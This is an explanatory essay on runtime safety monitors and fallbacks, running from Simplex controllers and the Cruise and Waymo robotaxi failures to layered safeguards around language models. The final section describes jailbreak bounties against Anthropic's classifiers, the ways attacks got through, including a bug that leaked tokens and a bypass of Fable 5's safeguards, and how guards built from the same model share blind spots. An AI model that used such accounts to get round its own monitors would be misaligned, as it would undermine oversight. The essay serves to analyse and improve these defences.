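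A system near the edge of the safe set can also switch rapidly between controllers, which wears out motors and makes its motion jerky. One remedy is to keep the simple controller in charge until the system is well inside the set again. Another is to replace the switch with a filter that changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues credit these filters with smoother control but note that they take more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists rapid switching as a problem of one common type of filter, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and prefers Simplex where computing power and time are limited.

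### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) presents two working examples. In both, a neural network and the safety software ran on the same computer board, separated by a software layer called a hypervisor. This separation is meant to provide Sha's protection property, so that the safety software continues to work even if an attacker takes over the network's half of the board.

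Their first system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The main controller was a small network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation, and the fallback was a standard linear controller. The four-number state x consisted of two angles and the speeds at which they changed. The researchers approximated the safe set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions:

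xᵀPx < 1

P is a table of numbers chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while staying inside the true safe set. xᵀPx is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor checked this value every 2 milliseconds, gave control to the fallback when it reached 1, and returned control to the network only when it fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands were arriving on time. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards falling, and the fallback took over and steadied it.

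The pendulum does not fully have the guarantee described above, because its monitor checked the current state and not the predicted next one. One bad command could in principle have moved the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state that the fallback could not recover from, though Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen in their tests. They left out the prediction because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true safe set and because there was little time to compute it. The slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

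The second system was a small wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its network steered using distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser pulses. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. In the outer zone it limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, in the middle zone to 1 m/s, and in the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers tested three kinds of danger:

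- They sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed limit from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, the zones slowed it down, and it finished the course without a safety stop.

These tests show that the mechanism works, but Nesti and colleagues report individual runs and give no collision rate. The side zones are the weakest part. The team made them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They justified this partly by assuming that the untrusted network would keep to its own speed limit of 1 m/s, an assumption their simulated attack violated. The rover avoided the walls in that run, but the safety argument for dangers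 from the side still depended on the network.

### When the monitor has to perceive the world

The rover's monitor did not have to identify objects, because every solid object near the floor of a corridor is an obstacle. On a public road, a monitor may need to distinguish a pedestrian from a cardboard box and determine where the object is going. Usually only machine learning can do this, and then the monitor depends on the kind of component it was supposed to protect against.

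*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains the problem by separating perception from action. A perception system builds a model of the surroundings, and an action system uses that model to choose what to do. Conventional software can check the chosen action against the model, using formulas like the one for braking, but the check can't be relied on if the model is wrong.

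They illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors first registered the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at 20 m/s travels 112 m in that time, nearly three times the stopping distance calculated above. But the software switched several times between classifying the victim as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never worked out the victim's path. Even a monitor with a perfect braking formula would have lacked the reliable path it needed to apply that formula.

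Bloomfield and Rushby call such monitors guards and judge them by where their information comes from. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a fully verified guard, because ordinary navigation equipment gives its position. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own closed track. The main options for a car on an open road are as follows.

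| Arrangement | How far engineers can justify trusting it |
|---|---|
| Guard uses the main system's model of the surroundings | Not enough, since both fail if the model is wrong |
| Guard uses a separate learned perception system | Not enough by itself, since neither model is verified |
| Different learned systems contribute to one shared model | Weakly |
| Conventional backup uses sensors that need no machine learning | Strongly, for the hazards it covers |
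| Conventional backup, plus a learned guard that acts earlier | Strongly for the same hazards, with fewer emergency stops |

A conventional backup is typically an emergency braking system, which is simple enough to verify but acts late and abruptly. Forward collisions are also only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of crashes by human drivers that has 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association, in which existing emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

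One proposal is to add layers, as nuclear power stations do. They have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that brings the plant back when it drifts too far, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a very high standard. In a self-driving car, a second learned system would watch for danger and act before the emergency brake had to. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstacle and stop the car hard, but a cautious middle layer could change lanes before that became necessary.

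The middle layer needs no proof of reliability, because the safety argument relies on the emergency brake. It only has to make hard stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Both learned systems may fail in the same confusing scene, but a modest reduction in hard stops is enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD (an ODD, or operational design domain, is the operating limits of a vehicle). Forward radar with emergency braking would suit dense traffic. On a motorway, longer-range cameras that don't use machine learning could trigger a gentler reduction in speed. A verified detector would choose between the backups. They consider this detector feasible because its task is much simpler than recognising everything on the road, but they don't report testing one.

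This approach is convincing for the hazards that a backup covers. For other kinds of crash, the car still depends on learned perception, and it is hard to show how much the layers reduce the risk.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Verified backups often stop a car when there is no need to. In Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, the safety layer uses lidar and a conventional geometric method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies:

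y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the method. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain, which sets a maximum safe speed. If that distance is 30 m for the smallest obstacle that matters, the braking formula gives a top speed of about 17 m/s. The safety layer cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, and its only response is a full stop.

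*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer finds a planned action unsafe, it sends the learned planner the obstacle's location so that the planner can make a new plan. The safety layer brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. It also uses the learned system's lane detection. It still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores those further away. This second change is more controversial, because certification standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified information of this kind.

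The designers allow the safety layer to use another function's output only if that function neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The safety layer may not use the output of an earlier processing stage, because one fault there could disable both the obstacle detector and its backup (a common-cause failure).

If only the learned obstacle detector fails, the original guarantee still holds. The two designs differ when lane detection fails as well. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both functions are faulty, the chance of a system failure is:

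- without a safety layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with Perception Simplex: f₁
- with Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

These come to 92%, 20% and 56% if, for example, f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5. The paper calls the added risk marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or the two functions rarely fail together.

The same scene could well cause both lane detection and obstacle detection to fail, because one neural network in the test system produced both outputs from the same cameras and lidar. Bansal and colleagues assume that lane detection is correct and compare this to the usual assumption that the brakes work. A car does need both, but engineers can test brakes by conventional means and have no equally strong evidence that a learned lane detector works.

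The researchers tested the lane-sharing design in a driving simulator, running each combination of system and situation ten times. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle every time.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

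No system hit the obstacle in the next lane, so most of Perception Simplex's stops there were unnecessary. The new design avoided many of these stops, but its successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. The researchers tested the other change, the chance to replan, in a separate simulator, where the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. They never tested the two changes together. All the obstacles were stationary, the weather was clear and there was no other traffic. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car crossing an intersection.

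### Tasks without a checkable safe set

Even when a monitor has accurate information, it can protect only against failures that its designers have defined. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions that caused no crash but ruined its trip, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden area. A standard Simplex monitor detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as with no monitor. A monitor that also made predictions about checkpoints, forbidden areas and remaining fuel raised the completion rate to 73%. This improvement was possible because the requirements for a successful trip could be specified.

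Many AI tasks have no such description. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose surrounding large general-purpose models in vehicles and robots with a Simplex layer, but they limit independent checks to outputs whose correctness can be specified formally. Sorted lists and computer-checkable mathematical proofs meet this condition, but a tumour diagnosis from an image does not, because checking it means solving the original problem again.

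Open-ended text is even harder to monitor, because it has no equivalent of a car's position and speed to measure, and the harm may come only later, when someone acts on the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby add that designers can anticipate the hazards of a system built for one function, whereas the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on everything people might use it for. Narrowing the model's function removes some of these hazards. For instance, the designers of a medical-advice tool can block all requests to its language model about making chemical weapons, because giving medical advice doesn't require them.

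For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, a monitor can check some safety requirements but not others. It can verify that an agent spends no more than $100 or changes files in only one folder, but it has no comparable test for whether an email from the agent will mislead its reader.

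## Choosing what the system does when it fails

An emergency brake protects people only when stopping is safe. A car that brakes for a cardboard box can stop on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. The monitor and the switch to the simpler controller may both work perfectly and still create a new danger, so designers have to choose the safe state as carefully as the mechanism that reaches it.

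### Minimal risk conditions

In automated driving, the state that a car should reach after a failure is called its minimal risk condition. The usual definition comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE that defines the field's terms. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside the document's stated scope.

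A car whose driving system fails has three main options, and the ones that leave it in a safer position require more of the system to still work. Stopping in the lane needs little more than working brakes, but other vehicles may hit the car or get stuck behind it. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it must still be able to steer, find a free space and detect anyone in the way. Continuing to a safe place, such as the next exit or the depot, leaves the least risk at the end but needs almost the whole driving system.

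Designers therefore choose the response to a fault based on which parts of the system still work. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted faults into five ranked "degraded states". Cruise (2024) described them in papers filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Finishes its shift |
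| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| DS3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | A secondary system slows it gradually and steers it clear of places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

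This ranking covers faults in the car itself. Cruise had separate rules for what to do after a collision, and those rules failed in October 2023.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

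The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on the other people or vehicles involved, the part of the car that was hit and the apparent severity. The car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. Here it should have stayed, but the software classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

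Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The software had misjudged the pedestrian's position because she was low on the ground and very close to the car, whose body blocked much of its lidar's view. The software had also lost track of what it was about to hit, but this didn't affect its response, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

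Cruise's design relied on the car being able to locate a person it had struck. Pulling over is sensible if nobody is under the car, but the software had to check for that using the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

A different fail-safe ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held the car back until one wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software never recognised that someone was trapped, but it classified the mismatch as a mechanical fault, entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped the car three seconds later. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

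Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers to make the cars clear the road quickly. Waiting would have given someone time to look at the video before the car moved, though it would not have freed the pedestrian.

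Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car in the same situation would remain stationary. The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles at the time. At those rates, they had about a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision over that distance, so driving experience alone would probably not have revealed the flaw.

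California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise later announced a new post of chief safety officer and the departure of its chief executive and other senior staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

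### The Waymo cars that waited

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, relied on the human check that Koopman wanted. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car that was unsure would ask a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

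They worked at first in this one too, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed, leaving cars waiting at intersections for a reply. Waymo had started returning some cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the rest.

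A small increase in demand can cause this. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a car that asks for help waits seven and a half minutes. Waymo's procedure was safe for one uncertain car, but it relied on only a few cars being uncertain at the same time, and the power cut was a common cause that affected all of them.

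Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so it overstates the problem with the signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, gives a less reassuring account. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and were on hold for most of it.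 The hotline had the same weakness as the confirmation requests, because many people needed it at once.

The two accounts also differ. Waymo reported no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the failed substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city admits that its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

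Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its rides. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. When this happens, remote staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region make fewer requests. This should prevent a similar backlog, but the cars also cross more dark intersections without a human check. The overall effect on safety depends on how often those checks were catching mistakes.

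Regulators have moved more slowly on emergency planning. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet size, and exercises to test them. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), saying that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo received approval in August 2026 to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The CPUC's proposed rules of September 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*) deal with permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but have no section on outages or emergency plans.

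*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a new California rule that penalizes companies when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. That is a long time for someone who needs an ambulance, and a company could comply without changing what its cars do in the first half-hour. In November the DMV also barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the ban followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, which is a separate problem from dark traffic lights.

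### Testing a proposed safe state

Cruise's car moved when it should have waited, and Waymo's cars waited when they should have moved. No single rule about stopping would have fixed both. Designers can instead ask four questions about any proposed safe state:

- Is it the same in every situation?
- Can the system reach it with failed sensors?
- Does it remain safe if every copy of the system enters it at once?
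- Can someone undo the action later?

These questions apply beyond cars, for example to a controller that automatically adjusts how much noradrenaline a hospital pump gives critically ill patients to keep up their blood pressure.

The safe state for an infusion pump depends on the drug. If a pump delivering opioid painkillers develops a fault, it should usually stop, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. But noradrenaline wears off within minutes, and a patient who depends on it may die if the pump stops. Two identical pumps may therefore need opposite fallbacks, so each pump needs a record of which drug it contains.

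The controller also needs a blood pressure reading, so its fallback has to work without one. The simplest choice is to hold the dose steady and sound an alarm. But if the sensor drifted for ten minutes before anyone noticed, the latest dose may already be wrong. A rate that a nurse set in advance doesn't depend on the sensor, though it may be out of date.

Suppose a faulty update puts all twelve pumps on a ward into this fallback at once. Two nurses are on duty, and each pump takes five minutes to check, so the last two patients wait 25 minutes for their checks to begin. A fixed dose that is safe for ten minutes would be enough if one pump failed, but not if all twelve did. Shutting down a widely used AI model raises a similar problem, because everyone who depends on it loses it at the same moment.

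If the pump holds the dose, the nurse can still change it later, but nobody can take back a large dose already given. When the situation is unclear, it makes sense for a system to take actions that keep other options open, and this is the best argument for making a car stay still after hitting someone. But waiting can also do permanent harm. Even if the stopped car later drives on, the patient in the delayed ambulance, or waiting for it, has still lost 40 minutes.

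### Degraded modes and redundancy

When stopping the system would be dangerous, engineers can keep its essential function going with a degraded mode, in which the system does less, or with redundancy, in which spare parts take over from failed ones.

A degraded mode works when a smaller task relies less on the parts that have failed. The car in the earlier braking example needed about 39 m to stop from 72 km/h. If it loses a sensor and can detect obstacles only 20 m away, it can still drive safely at about 50 km/h, which is enough to leave a tunnel or clear an intersection. Some language-model services similarly pass requests to a weaker model.

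Most of the extra work of supporting degraded modes is in design and testing. With five degraded states plus normal operation, Cruise's cars have 15 ways to drop from one state to a worse one, and a car might make any of these changes in the middle of a turn. Degraded modes are also rare, so engineers learn little about them from daily driving. Westinghouse's train brake doesn't have this problem because drivers use the emergency mechanism at every routine stop.

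One backup computer may not be enough to keep a system running after a fault. If two computers do the same calculation and disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one has failed, so the pair can stop the system safely but can't be trusted to continue. With three computers, two can outvote the third and carry on, which makes the system fail-operational. Two can be enough if each can reliably detect its own faults. The redundant computers also need separate power and wiring, or one broken cable could disable them all.

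More parts also mean more repairs. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, then in a set of three, one fails about every 3,300 hours. The system keeps running on the other two, but it has no way to settle a disagreement between them. Operators usually respond by finishing the task soon, so a fail-operational car still needs somewhere safe to stop.

The same applies to people who act as the backup. A company that hired enough remote staff to handle a citywide power cut would have little for them to do on most other days, so it has an incentive to hire only enough for an average day.

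Redundancy protects best against parts that break independently, and much less against a flawed design whose parts all work as intended. Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction that contributed to the Cruise crash. Running three copies of the same software, with the same map and the same blocked view, would have produced the same decision to pull over.

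## Filters and fallbacks around general-purpose models

For a language model that only answers questions, the simplest safe state is to give no answer, which the model can do immediately. Deciding when to stop is harder, because a monitor has to determine from text whether an answer would help someone cause serious harm, and the same text may be useful to both a doctor and a poisoner. No single check does this reliably, so developers use several. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude developer Anthropic, calls this approach "defense in depth".

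### One request and six layers

A pharmacologist might ask Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to help turn part of a snake's venom into a drug for high blood pressure. The request is legitimate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating venom components that make blood pressure crash. But the same help could be useful to someone making a poison, so the request is "dual-use" and may meet up to six layers of safeguards.

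| Layer | Information available | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Who is asking, and the account's history | Refuse access, or apply looser or stricter rules |
| Input classifier | The request and whatever else the model reads | Block the request or send it to another model |
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Decline, or answer only the harmless part |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it | Stop the answer partway |
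| Later review | Many conversations over a longer period | Find patterns of misuse and improve the other layers |
| Suspension | The findings of the other layers | Close the account |

Developers can use account checks to tighten or loosen a model's safeguards for particular users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card says the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says approved scientists and security specialists can use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Checks on other users are crude. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

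The input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that sorts requests into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that on the Fable models the classifier also checks files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The classifier would probably block the pharmacologist's request, because drug design is one of the subjects that Fable passes to a weaker model.

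If the classifier misses a request, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. People try to get around such refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model does answer, the output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off, though the user may have already read part of it.

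Someone could also split a harmful project into twenty innocent-looking questions and ask them over a month. Reviewing the conversations later is the most likely way to catch this, though only after the model has answered some of the questions. Such review also requires someone to keep the conversations, which many business customers don't want. Anthropic is introducing a system in which these customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which presumably leaves reviewers little to examine.

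A user whose account is suspended can open another. Anthropic says that competitors who copy its models' abilities often do so through thousands of fake accounts.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described an early version of Anthropic's input and output classifiers. The team began with a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote sample questions and answers of both kinds, and software translated and reworded them to add variety. The team trained the classifiers on these samples. After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

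The paper covers two systems, whose results should be considered separately. The first was a prototype built to be as hard to break as possible. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

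The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. When the graders required full detail, the best participant answered six questions across all of their reports. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product.

One report at first seemed to succeed. Investigators found that the classifier had detected the harmful answer, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through. Of the four steps in an active safeguard, detection and decision had worked, but action had failed.

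The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and a constitution about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures made the method look practical, but the drop in jailbreaks was measured against automated attacks. People had spent their thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts on the prototype, which was too strict to deploy.

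Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help someone trying to carry out a long technical process. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, which makes the chance of getting ten in a row 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its assumption that the steps are independent makes the safeguard look more effective. A real attacker who fails at one step can try again or look elsewhere.

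### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) addresses a weakness in the earlier design, whose output classifier read each answer without the question and so could miss an answer whose meaning depended on it. The researchers replaced the input classifier with one that reads the question and answer together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute.

To reduce computation, the system runs a light check first and a heavier one only on the traffic that the first check flags. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm usually only triggers the second check.

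Participants in a new bounty programme attacked the designs. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Classifier cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
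| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and the only serious flaw took 30 hours to find. But at the earlier design's rate of flaws per attempt, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the two-stage design without the probe, they would have produced one or none about half the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

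No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This suggests that the result depends partly on who is attacking.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they measured the earlier design on production traffic themselves, its rate was 0.073%. Relative to that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

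Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Two attacks on the earlier design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The wide gap between the two results worried the researchers, because other attacks might reduce performance less.

### Guards built from the same kind of model

Researchers at the University of York object that a model guarding another model of the same kind may share its blind spots. The concern is reasonable because Sharma and colleagues built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. If an unusual request caused both the model and its classifiers to fail, that would be a common-cause failure.

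The classifiers catch attacks that the model's trained refusals miss. In a sample of the prompts that participants had used against the prototype, 14% succeeded against the trained refusals alone. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. A likely reason is that the classifiers only have to judge content, while the main model also has to be helpful.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to offering a developers' reply. They compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less compute.

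This supports using different kinds of monitor, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The probe depends on the guarded model's own activations, and the separate classifier is also a Claude model. Both learned from data based on the same constitution, so both could miss a hazard it omits. Their errors are less correlated but still not independent, which affects any calculation of the combined failure rate. Attackers also look specifically for inputs on which both fail.

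### Sending requests to a weaker model

Since the launch of Fable 5, when a classifier fires, Anthropic usually gives the user an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. At first this was Claude Opus 4.8. By autumn, requests about biology and chemistry, and some about developing AI models, went to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still went to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

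Falling back to a weaker model is useful because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. Whether the fallback leads to a true safe state depends on what the weaker model can do. For biology, Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 and so can't give a malicious user as much help. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request again. The fallback therefore reduces the hazard without removing it, much like a car's degraded mode.

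The June suspension shows how this can go wrong. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

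But Opus 4.8 could already do the work, so sending it there is unsafe if the work is dangerous, and the block mainly inconveniences people if it is harmless. Anthropic considers it harmless, describing it as routine defensive security that its classifiers block only out of caution. That is plausible, given how many models could do it. Because blocked requests go to Opus, the fallback protects only against tasks that Fable can do and Opus can't. Each time Anthropic replaces the fallback with a more capable model, it has to check that the new model still can't do the dangerous tasks.

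The fallback also fails one of the tests for a safe state, because the system can't reach it when its sensor, the classifier, fails. A request that fools the classifier stays with the stronger model. Developers who connect to Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request ends, which is safe for a chat but possibly not for an agent halfway through moving a company's files. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well models operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

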